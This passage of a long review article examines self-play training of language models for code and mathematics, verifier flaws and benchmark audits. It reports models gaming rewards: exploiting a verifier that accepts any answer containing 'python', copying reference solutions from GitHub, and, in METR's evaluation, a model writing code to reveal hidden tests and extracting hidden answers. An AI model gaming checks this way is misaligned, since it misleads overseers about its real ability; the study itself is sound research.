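| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.6 on coding, slightly above the 61.3 of the best comparable model, which had trained on 12,000 selected coding problems. At this scale, tasks that a model wrote for itself were about as useful as tasks that people had collected.

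Zhao and colleagues also point out that larger models gained more, which would be encouraging if it continued, but the trend comes entirely from mathematics. Although the models practised on code, their coding gains did not rise with size and were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points from the smallest model to the largest. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's coding gain came from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, where its score rose from 19.9 to 31.7. On the other two benchmarks it rose by 3.0 and 0.3.

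The gains in mathematics are harder to interpret. Models trained on human coding problems improved at mathematics by only 0.65 points on average, so the self-play models apparently learned something more general from their self-made puzzles. But they started with low scores because nobody had yet trained them to answer questions. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B went from 27.5 to 38.4 with self-play, while the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions already scored 37.0. Some of the gain may have come from the model learning to use what it already knew.

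When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, the overall average for that 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4, and the coding average only from 55.2 to 54.8. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the overall average more, to 43.8. Variety in the tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for finding the right difficulty. Starting the store of tasks with human-written problems from the practice site LeetCode raised coding scores at first, but they plateaued at about the same level as without those problems.

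### New abilities or fewer attempts

A model can succeed more often on its first attempt without having learned to solve anything new. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, its average rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only A. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

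*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) makes this comparison for Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using two coding benchmarks and AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. The self-play models did better than the original models with few attempts but worse with many, though the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish that self-play removed any abilities, and they show no sign that it added any. Self-play seems mainly to have made solutions that the original model could already find more likely.

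Chae and colleagues also argue that this limit holds in principle. Training raises or lowers the probability of answers the model has produced, so an answer with a probability of zero can never appear. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so a second version of the argument covers answers with tiny probabilities. The combined probability of these answers can grow only by a limited factor at each update.

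This second version of the argument proves less than it seems to, because the factors multiply. If each update made an answer 10% more likely, the answer would be 190 million times as likely after 200 updates. AlphaGo Zero's initial random network also gave every legal move some probability, so a superhuman game was possible from the first day, though extremely unlikely. Many rounds of small improvements made such games routine. The argument is a good reason to expect slow progress on problems that the model almost never solves, but it doesn't establish a fixed boundary. The remaining evidence is the measurement, which covers two fairly small models and one self-play method.

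Chae and colleagues sampled 800 deduction tasks from different points in training and found that the proposer's later tasks were harder, as intended. They also changed the reward to $1 - 2\,|s - 0.5|$, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Validation accuracy fell by 2%, so Absolute Zero's problem was not a lack of control over difficulty.

### An exact judge and useless theorems

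Sceptics say that self-play for code will suffer because tests are a flawed verifier. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, avoided that problem by having their model write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. They claim that in principle nothing limits what self-play can learn, but observe that in practice it stops improving. They then ask how many problems from a fixed list a model can solve if it trains for a very long time.

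The list had 3,323 problems, from school mathematics to undergraduate level, which a program had translated into Lean. The researchers had removed easy problems and as many false ones as they could find. The proposer and solver both started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on Lean proofs. Each round went like this:

1. For every problem on the list that was still unsolved, the proposer wrote a related problem that was meant to be easier.
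2. The solver attempted each listed problem and each new one eight times, and Lean checked the proofs.
3. The solver trained on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it had solved in at most half its attempts.
4. The proposer trained on a reward for the problems it had written.

When that reward depended only on the solve rate, the proposer's problems got worse. After about 4 million generated answers, the proposer began to write many more problems that the solver could sometimes solve, but they were long and convoluted. More than 80% of them asked for a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with less than 10% of the problems on the list, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as normal. Such problems can be provable and still confusing, because only one of the statements has to be true, which is probably why they earned high rewards. The solver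 got more practice material than before but did worse on the real problems.

The theorems were not worth proving, and this was not due to errors in the Lean checker, which only decides whether a proof is valid. Exact checking was therefore not enough to replace the opponent, even in mathematics.

### The guide

Bailey and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding a third copy of the model, called the guide, to grade the proposer's work. It scored each new problem for relevance to its unsolved target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundant assumptions (0 or 1). These combine into

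$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. The proposer's reward is this score times $1-s$. It earns nothing if the solver never succeeds, or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the round.

A problem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions has a guide score of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. For an equally relevant problem with many unrelated "or" clauses, the proposer earns zero at any solve rate.

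People set the guide's standards. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the problems from a long trial run, then rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. AlphaZero needed no such work because the rules of Go don't allow a badly posed game. The guide also stayed the same throughout training, and Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems would need one that learns which stepping stones help.

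With the guide, the small model passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, it had solved more of the listed problems than a version of DeepSeek-Prover with 671 billion parameters. However, the small model had an advantage because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on the list throughout, while the large model had four attempts at each.

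More interestingly, self-play eventually solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Bailey and colleagues chose those problems because one ordinary run failed on them, and the self-play run generated twice as many answers, so a longer or repeated ordinary run might have solved some too. Still, the self-play model made steady progress on them from the start, as we would expect if the generated tasks served as stepping stones.

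### Which parts of the method mattered

Bailey and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, except that the version without target problems also had no guide:

| Version | Share of the list solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Lower than without the guide, but higher than ordinary reinforcement learning |
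| Proposer doesn't see the unsolved problems, and no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| A different training method for the solver | No better than that method without self-play |

The guide's advantage is only 1.6 points, and refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the estimated ceiling by about 1.1 points. But the measured solve rate was higher with the guide throughout training, so the benefit is probably real but small. The convoluted theorems did less harm than their appearance suggests, at least over 200 rounds.

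Showing the proposer an unsolved problem made a much bigger difference. Without one, it still produced plenty of problems that were difficult for the solver, but they didn't help with the list of problems that people wanted solved. This is the clearest measurement so far of tasks that are hard but useless, and it shows that the useful direction came from that list.

A proposer that never trained was a reasonable substitute at first, and DeepMind's AlphaProof relied on one. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer wrote, and useful practice ran out. Here a proposer that kept learning clearly helped, whereas it added little in Absolute Zero. The longer training run may explain the difference.

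The last row of the table is about variety. Bailey and colleagues tried training the solver with CISPO, a popular method that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The solver's answers quickly became almost identical. If all eight attempts are nearly the same proof, they all pass or all fail. The proposer gets no reward either way, so it can't learn what a moderately difficult problem looks like. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by using the simpler training rule in step 3. Chae and colleagues saw the same loss of variety in Absolute Zero.

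### A ceiling by construction

The estimated ceilings come from a curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of problems solved after $C$ generated answers, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the halfway point of the curve, and $B$ sets its steepness. As $C$ grows, the fraction approaches 1 and $R_C$ approaches the ceiling, $A$.

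This formula levels off whatever the data look like. Fitting it therefore estimates where the ceiling is if there is one, but can't show whether self-play plateaus. Jones could confirm that his curve for Hex ended at perfect play, but nobody has a perfect prover to compare with on this list of theorems.

The estimate is at least fairly stable. When Bailey and colleagues left out the last 30% of the training data, the estimated ceiling fell by 1.6%. They use the estimate to supplement the long training runs, not replace them. Taken literally, it means about 1,090 of the 3,323 problems would stay unsolved however long the model trained. Some of those may be impossible, because the automatic translation into Lean introduced errors and another language model did the final check for false statements.

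### Tasks that only look new

A model can learn from tasks it writes itself because it can't work out every consequence of a program in advance. Although a program and its input determine the output, running the program can still teach the model something. Similarly, the rules of Go determine perfect play, but AlphaZero still had to discover how to play well.

The position paper by Liu and colleagues uses the term *learnable information* for what a particular model can learn from its data. They think it stops growing when self-play plateaus. In an experiment on Absolute Zero's three task types, they found that the amount of learnable information rose and fell considerably between rounds.

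Liu and colleagues propose three changes. Improvements in the solver should also improve the proposer and the verifier. The model should grow, or spend more computation on each answer, as the tasks become richer. The proposer should look for new material outside the loop. Absolute Zero keeps the model the same size and gives it only a Python interpreter. The experiment supports their diagnosis but does not test whether the three changes would keep a model improving.

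*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account of how the information runs out. It examines R-Zero, an earlier method in which a proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language. R-Zero has no exact verifier and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. On a model with 4 billion parameters, R-Zero raised the average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but by the fifth round the score had fallen to 42.9.

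R-Zero penalised repetitive questions, but only by comparing their wording with others in the same batch. The questions became more repetitive during training even though the penalty fell. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions to be equivalent to an old one early on and 84% later. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes a puzzle about cars and wheels that needs the same two equations.

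Li and colleagues added a record of all earlier questions and had a coding model turn each question into a short program, so that they could compare questions by solution method instead of wording. With both changes, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6 after five. Removing the record lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. Their version still trained on majority answers, so wrong answers alone can't explain R-Zero's decline.

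Five rounds are not many, though, and GPT-4o still judged 53% of the new questions in the last round to be repeats. The questions got harder slowly, with the untrained model's accuracy falling from 47.5% on the first round's questions to 39% on the fifth round's. The broader average, which includes general reasoning, rose by only 0.4 points over the last two rounds. These tasks were mathematics, but a model that writes coding tasks could also repeat itself, by writing tasks that need the same loop with different variable names.

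### Programs that do have opponents

Some programs compete directly with each other, so they don't need a proposer. The oldest well-known example is Core War, a game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code, and wins by being the last one running. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions at random, some copy themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

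*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write warriors and then modify them repeatedly, keeping the versions that fought best. The warriors improved, but the language model itself didn't learn anything. Warriors that had to beat just one opponent generalized poorly. As a group, they beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but a typical one beat only about 28%.

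Kumar and colleagues then ran the process in rounds, and each new warrior had to beat all the earlier winners, which resembles fictitious play. Over many rounds, the warriors got better against human-written programs they had not faced before. Warriors from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, which suggests that they were approaching the same general strategy. This result with code is much closer to what happened in Go than the proposer experiments are, because Core War had exact rules, a clear winner and an opponent that improved.

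*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tests language models by having the programs they write compete. Two models each maintain a codebase over 15 rounds. In each round, they can study the logs of earlier matches and edit their code, and then their programs play each other. The six games include Core War, poker and a tank battle. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall with an Elo rating of 1,389, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 1,360.

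The models were poor at learning from losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Part of that drop is expected, because a loss is more likely against a strong opponent, which will probably win the next round too. But Yang and colleagues found that the models often invented reasons for their losses and changed their code without checking that the change helped.

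They also had models work their way up a ladder of 264 human-written Core War programs. No model reached the top, although GPT-5 mini got to number 260. Yet GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models when they played one another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had by far the highest, got only to number 205. The formats differ, because the human programs stayed the same while rival models kept changing their code. Even so, success against other models was a bad predictor of success against people's programs, much as KataGo's strength in ordinary games didn't protect it from a specialised adversary. All eight models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the same mismatch could affect any model that trains mainly against itself or other models.

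Players in a contest learn whatever helps them win. In Core War, that includes planning, writing efficient code and preparing for hostile behaviour, which are all useful elsewhere. But in CodeClash, the models' codebases became messier and more repetitive as the rounds went on, and the models weren't penalised because only the matches affected the score. Messy code would be a serious problem for a company that had to maintain it for ten years. Neither study trained a language model on the contests, so neither shows whether such training would make a model better at ordinary programming.

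Computer security is the most practical field with real opponents. An attacker looks for a weakness, a defender repairs it, and the attacker then has to find a less obvious one. Each side's progress makes the other's work harder, as in Go. A computer can judge some of these contests, for instance by checking whether the attacker read a secret file. Kumar and colleagues suggest using their method for security, though they tested it only in the Core War simulator.

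But even here, somebody still has to write tests. If the defender only has to protect the file, switching the server off is a perfect defence. The rules therefore have to require that the service still works for its normal users, and the tests have to check that it does.

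## Whether tests can replace the rules of a game

The rules of Go determine the correct result of every finished game. Even the games that KataGo lost by passing too early were real losses under the Tromp-Taylor rules. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, because each test checks only one case. A payroll program, for example, has to pay every employee correctly every month.

### The test-oracle problem

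In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is right. A complete oracle rarely exists, which is known as the test-oracle problem. To check a program's output, somebody has to know what it should have been. Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist, pointed out in 1982 that people sometimes write a program because they don't know the answer. In other cases, a person can work out the right output for a few inputs but not for all. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all.

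*Propose, Solve, Verify* defines two ways a verifier can fail. Let $Y_x$ be the set of acceptable programs for a task $x$, and $Z_x$ the set that the verifier accepts. The verifier is *sound* if $Z_x \subseteq Y_x$, meaning everything it accepts is right. It is *complete* if $Y_x \subseteq Z_x$, meaning it accepts everything that is right. The rules of Go are both sound and complete by definition. A test suite is usually unsound. For example, a function could pass the five sorting tests by sorting only the first three numbers. Tests can also be incomplete, for instance if they require a function name that the task doesn't specify.

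More tests help with the first problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in training language models. It reports that models' measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell by up to 29% when the problems had 80 times as many tests.

### How a few wrong programs can take over

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task are right, and another 2% are wrong but pass the tests. Of the 12% that earn a reward, one in six is wrong. On a harder task, where only 0.1% of attempts are right and another 2% are wrong but pass, about 95% of the rewarded attempts are wrong (2 out of 2.1). The share rises because right programs are much rarer, while wrong ones pass as often as before.

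Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this kind of training to natural selection, because behaviours with above-average rewards become more common. In the simplest update they consider, each behaviour grows with its current share and its reward:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta r_j}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attempts that use behaviour $i$, $r_i$ is its reward (1 or 0), and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. A right program and a wrong one that passes both have a reward of 1, so their shares grow by the same factor and the ratio between them never changes. If passing behaviours double relative to failing ones in every round ($e^{\eta} = 2$), the two tasks develop like this:

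| Rounds of training | Easier task: attempts that pass | Easier task: attempts that are right | Harder task: attempts that pass | Harder task: attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 81% | 68% | 41% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 83% | 95.6% | 4.6% |
| 15 | 99.98% | 83% | 99.9% | 4.8% |

Training does help on the harder task, where correct programs become 48 times as common. But a developer who looked only at the test results would think the model had mastered the task. Once every attempt passes the tests, the model also stops improving, because it can't learn anything more from the task.

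GRPO, a widely used update that compares attempts within a group, doesn't preserve the ratio. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, it favours whichever successful behaviour was most common at the start, until the others disappear. They apply this to several right ways of solving a problem. But a wrong program that always passes the tests gets the same reward as a right one, so the same mathematics suggests that one common mistake could eliminate the right programs. If the right program was more common at the start, it would eliminate the mistake instead.

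The harder task matters more for self-play, which is supposed to keep moving toward problems the solver can barely solve. False positives could also mislead the proposer. If one in eight wrong programs passes the tests for an impossible task, Absolute Zero's reward for proposing that task rises from zero to 7/8, as if the task were ideal practice.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

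The calculation assumes that a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, as it does with a fixed set of tests. The result is very different if the errors are random. Suppose that on the harder task every wrong program has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, independently of the others. About 95% of the first batch of rewards would still go to wrong programs. But a right program passes every time, while any particular wrong one rarely passes again, so after 15 rounds about 96% of attempts would be right.

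Rad and colleagues summarise random errors in a single number,

$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FP}} - \delta_{\text{FN}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong program and $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If $J$ is above zero, the model learns, though more slowly as $J$ falls. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In the random version of the harder task, $J$ is 0.98, so training should go almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Their experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors showed the predicted change of direction at zero.

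This explains much of the apparent disagreement about how good tests need to be. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers flipped test results at random while training a coding model. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the results for up to 15% of whole groups of attempts lowered performance by less than two points, while flipping them for 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The paper explicitly excludes persistent blind spots from these experiments.

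*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) covers persistent verifier errors. In one experiment on arithmetic problems, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned to include the word and its true success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct verifier. When adding the word worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt the trick and learned almost normally.

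However, the researchers had planted these errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of errors that already existed in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy's rewards came from the original tests, and the other's came from an extended set with about 105 tests per task. The original tests inflated the first copy's reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the second copy scored only 0.20 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

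About half of the false positives were real bugs, and in the other cases the program wasn't clearly wrong. The false positives didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. This is encouraging for training on ordinary tests, but the main runs lasted only 400 steps. The tasks were also short ones that even small models can often solve, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks where correct programs are rare.

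Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. They found no training studies for long, multi-step software tasks, so the evidence on those tasks comes from audits of the tests.

### Tests from real projects

Most of these audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a bug report with the tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug. A model gets the report and the code but not the tests. Its fix has to pass the new tests without breaking the old ones.

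OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

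Most of the flaws cause tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. One problem's tests required a new function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

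In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes were the main problem in only 4.1% of tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second. OpenAI notes that developers wrote the benchmark's tests to check particular changes, not to define every acceptable way of making them.

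The same problem affects training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding models. An AI model flagged tests that might be too strict. To confirm that a test was too strict, a coding agent had to write an alternative fix that followed the task description but failed the test. By this standard, 1,091 tasks, or 48%, had tests that could reject a correct fix.

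Rejecting a correct program is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one, because the model misses a reward instead of learning a mistake. But rejecting correct programs also increases the share of rewards that go to wrong ones. If tests on the easier task rejected nine out of ten correct programs, only 1% of attempts would be correct and pass, while 2% would still be wrong and pass, so two thirds of the rewards would go to wrong programs. Overly strict tests can also teach a model to guess what the original developer wrote instead of solving the problem in its own way.

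OpenAI's audits are much less informative about false positives, because the first started from problems that a model had failed. Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct search, in which an automated attacker repeatedly tried to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, had wrong or exploitable tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, the figure was only 2 of 62. The quality of tests therefore depends heavily on who made them and how.

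Better tests are possible, but it is hard to make tests reject more wrong fixes without also rejecting correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Its new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed, about one in five. Before that, the researchers had found 53 tasks where the new tests were tied to details of the original developer's fix, and had to change or remove them. Task descriptions are also hard to repair. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs stated the missing requirement without giving away the solution and then passed a second audit.

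AI models can do more of this checking as they improve, and OpenAI says flaws are already easier to find than they were a short time ago. But a better coding model may also find weaknesses in tests that were adequate for an earlier one, whereas the rules of Go never needed repair as programs got stronger.

### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

A model can also pass the tests by copying the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The new version of the benchmark therefore blocks network access while the model works.

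METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a larger version of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate versions of its work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

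GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, and METR (2026) gives three estimates of its time horizon:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

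All three estimates use the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. Part of the difficulty is that few of METR's tasks are long. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other evidence, METR thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, so the 270-hour estimate looks much too high.

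METR had to find the suspicious attempts and decide which ones broke the rules. An automatic training loop would have to do the same for millions of attempts, and it would reward any trick it missed.

### Replacing tests with proofs

The best response to these problems is formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses formal verification in self-play through Verus, a tool for checking programs written in a subset of the Rust programming language.

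A Verus specification has conditions on the input, marked `requires`, and conditions on the output, marked `ensures`. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the paper gives this specification in logical notation:

- The list contains at least one number (`requires`).
- No number in the list is larger than the result (`ensures`).
- The result is one of the numbers in the list (`ensures`).

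The obvious program goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. Verus can't try this on every list, so the programmer adds a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true at every step. Here the invariant is that the stored number comes from the part of the list already examined and that nothing in that part is larger. Verus translates the program, the invariant and the specification into logical formulas, and another program called an SMT solver tries to prove them. If it succeeds, the function is correct for lists of any length, assuming Verus itself works properly.

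Proofs give a much better result for the harder task in the earlier calculation. If 0.1% of attempts are right initially and no wrong program passes, about half of attempts are right after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen.

Verus can still reject a correct program, usually because the proof lacks a necessary hint. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general tool for an ordinary programming language can accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one. Verus errs by rejecting correct programs, which is less dangerous than accepting incorrect ones.

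### Self-play with Verus

*Propose, Solve, Verify* starts with a set of specifications derived from human-written problems, but never trains on human-written solutions. The solver is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification, writing both the program and the hints for its proof, and Verus checks them.
2. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the attempts that Verus accepted, using at most one solution per specification.
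3. They label each specification by its solve rate. It is easy at 80% or above, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible if every attempt failed.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled examples, three from each group, and writes new specifications at a requested level of difficulty. These join the old ones for the next round.

The solver trains only on successes because Verus can fail to verify a correct program, which GRPO would then penalise. The proposer is not trained, so it adapts only through changes in its examples and their labels.

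They compared the method with AlphaVerus, which prompts a model with examples, and with a version of their own training that never adds new specifications. In the main experiment, the model practised on each benchmark's own specifications without seeing solutions. The table shows how often the first attempt succeeded:

| Benchmark | AlphaVerus | Training without new specifications | *Propose, Solve, Verify* |
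|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus, 274 problems | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| MBPP, 78 problems | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval, 85 functions | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 9.6x" compares the model's 36.8% on MBPP with 3.8% for the version without new specifications. This is the most flattering comparison, because that version did worse on MBPP than AlphaVerus. The model's success rate was 5.7 times AlphaVerus's. With ten attempts per problem, success on MBPP rose from 24.6% for AlphaVerus to 53.7%. The model therefore solved more problems, whereas the Absolute Zero models that Chae and colleagues tested only needed fewer attempts.

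A model can't always practise on the specifications of the benchmark it will be tested on. When the researchers started from Dafny2Verus and tested on the other two benchmarks, training with new specifications still beat training without them, by 25.3% to 11.0% on MBPP and 16.2% to 11.0% on HumanEval. Increasing the number of new specifications from 4,000 to 32,000 per round raised the MBPP result from 21.8% to 32.0%, but left HumanEval at about 14%. More practice on one kind of problem didn't always help with another, even though the model was rewarded only for proven programs.

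The researchers also removed parts of the method, and averaged the results over the three benchmarks and over one, five and ten attempts:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.3 |
| No difficulty labels for the proposer | 40.9 |
| The same examples in every proposer prompt | 38.7 |
| Training on all solutions, verified or not | 27.9 |

Verification clearly mattered most. But the last version had no check, so the comparison doesn't show how much better proofs are than a good set of tests. Measuring that directly would require training the same solver on the same tasks, once with rewards from proofs and once with rewards from tests, as Zhang did with two sets of tests.

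The labels gave the proposer only loose control over difficulty. Specifications labeled easy had an average solve rate of 55%, compared with 36% for those labeled hard. Varied examples helped more, producing about two and a half times as many distinct specifications.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what anyone wanted. In the example of finding the largest number in a list, suppose the specification omits the condition that the result must come from the list. A function that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number its data type allows, then meets the specification, and Verus will correctly prove that it does.

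*Propose, Solve, Verify* illustrates formal verification with a sorting function whose output must be in ascending order. That condition alone would also accept the earlier faulty function that removes duplicates, and even a function that returns an empty list. A proper specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A gap like this is a persistent error because any program that exploits it will pass every time.

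Experts make such mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks for formal proofs, 398 of which a computer could confirm. Some statements were so weak that proving them meant nothing, and others were impossible to prove. They also mention a system that translates mathematical answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, roughly the share of wrong rewards in the easier task above.

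This gap matters less when the programs are only for practice. If the solver satisfies a strange specification from the proposer, it has still written a correct program. But strange specifications can be poor practice, as the convoluted theorems in Lean were. The paper's filter checks only that new specifications are well formed, and nothing else in the loop checks whether anyone would want the resulting programs.

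The gap matters once somebody wants to use the software. A company that orders a payroll program describes it in ordinary language, and someone has to turn that description into logic. Suppose the company says employees get extra pay for working more than 40 hours a week, but doesn't say whether paid holidays count toward the 40. Verus can prove a program correct under either reading, but only the company can say which one it meant.

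## Whether software is one fixed game

Python's rules determine what any program will do when it runs, but not which programs people need. With only a Python interpreter, the person in Wei and colleagues' thought experiment could find out how Python rounds a negative number, but not why an online shop checks its stock again just before taking payment, or what a payroll system has to do when somebody leaves mid-month.

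DeepMind tested AlphaZero on the games it had trained on, so whatever helped it win in training also helped in the test. Software developers, however, work on a changing mix of tasks, and a model could keep getting better at the tasks it generates without getting better at the ones developers do. Several recent methods try to prevent this by basing the model's tasks on something people have made.

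### A bug in five files

Self-play SWE-RL starts from a collection of Docker images, each a packaged copy of a software project with everything it needs to run already installed. The model gets no bug report and isn't told which programming language the project uses, where its tests are or how to run them. A single model plays two roles under different instructions, first as the injector, which explores a project and plants a bug, and then as the solver, which tries to repair it. The model is an intermediate version of Code World Model with 32 billion parameters that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

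The injector has to submit five files. Suppose the project contains the sorting function from earlier along with its five tests:

| File | Purpose | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests | Runs the five tests |
| List of test files | Names the files to restore before scoring a repair | Names the file with the five tests |
| Parser | Turns the output into a list of passes and failures | Reports that test 4 failed |
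| Bug patch | Breaks the code | Makes the function remove duplicates |
| Test-weakening patch | Removes or loosens tests that would catch the bug | Deletes test 4 |

The test-weakening patch also provides the task description. The solver receives the broken project without test 4, plus a message that shows test 4 as a new test the code doesn't yet pass. Before the solver starts, the system deletes the project's version history, which still contains the correct code.

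The solver never gets a description of the bug in words. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write bug reports, but the reports tended to copy the tests, made little logical sense and ended up following the same pattern.

### Checking the bug

The system accepts a bug only if it passes a series of automatic checks:

1. The listed test files exist in the original project and include every file that the test-weakening patch changes.
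2. On the original code, the script and parser report more than a set number of passing tests.
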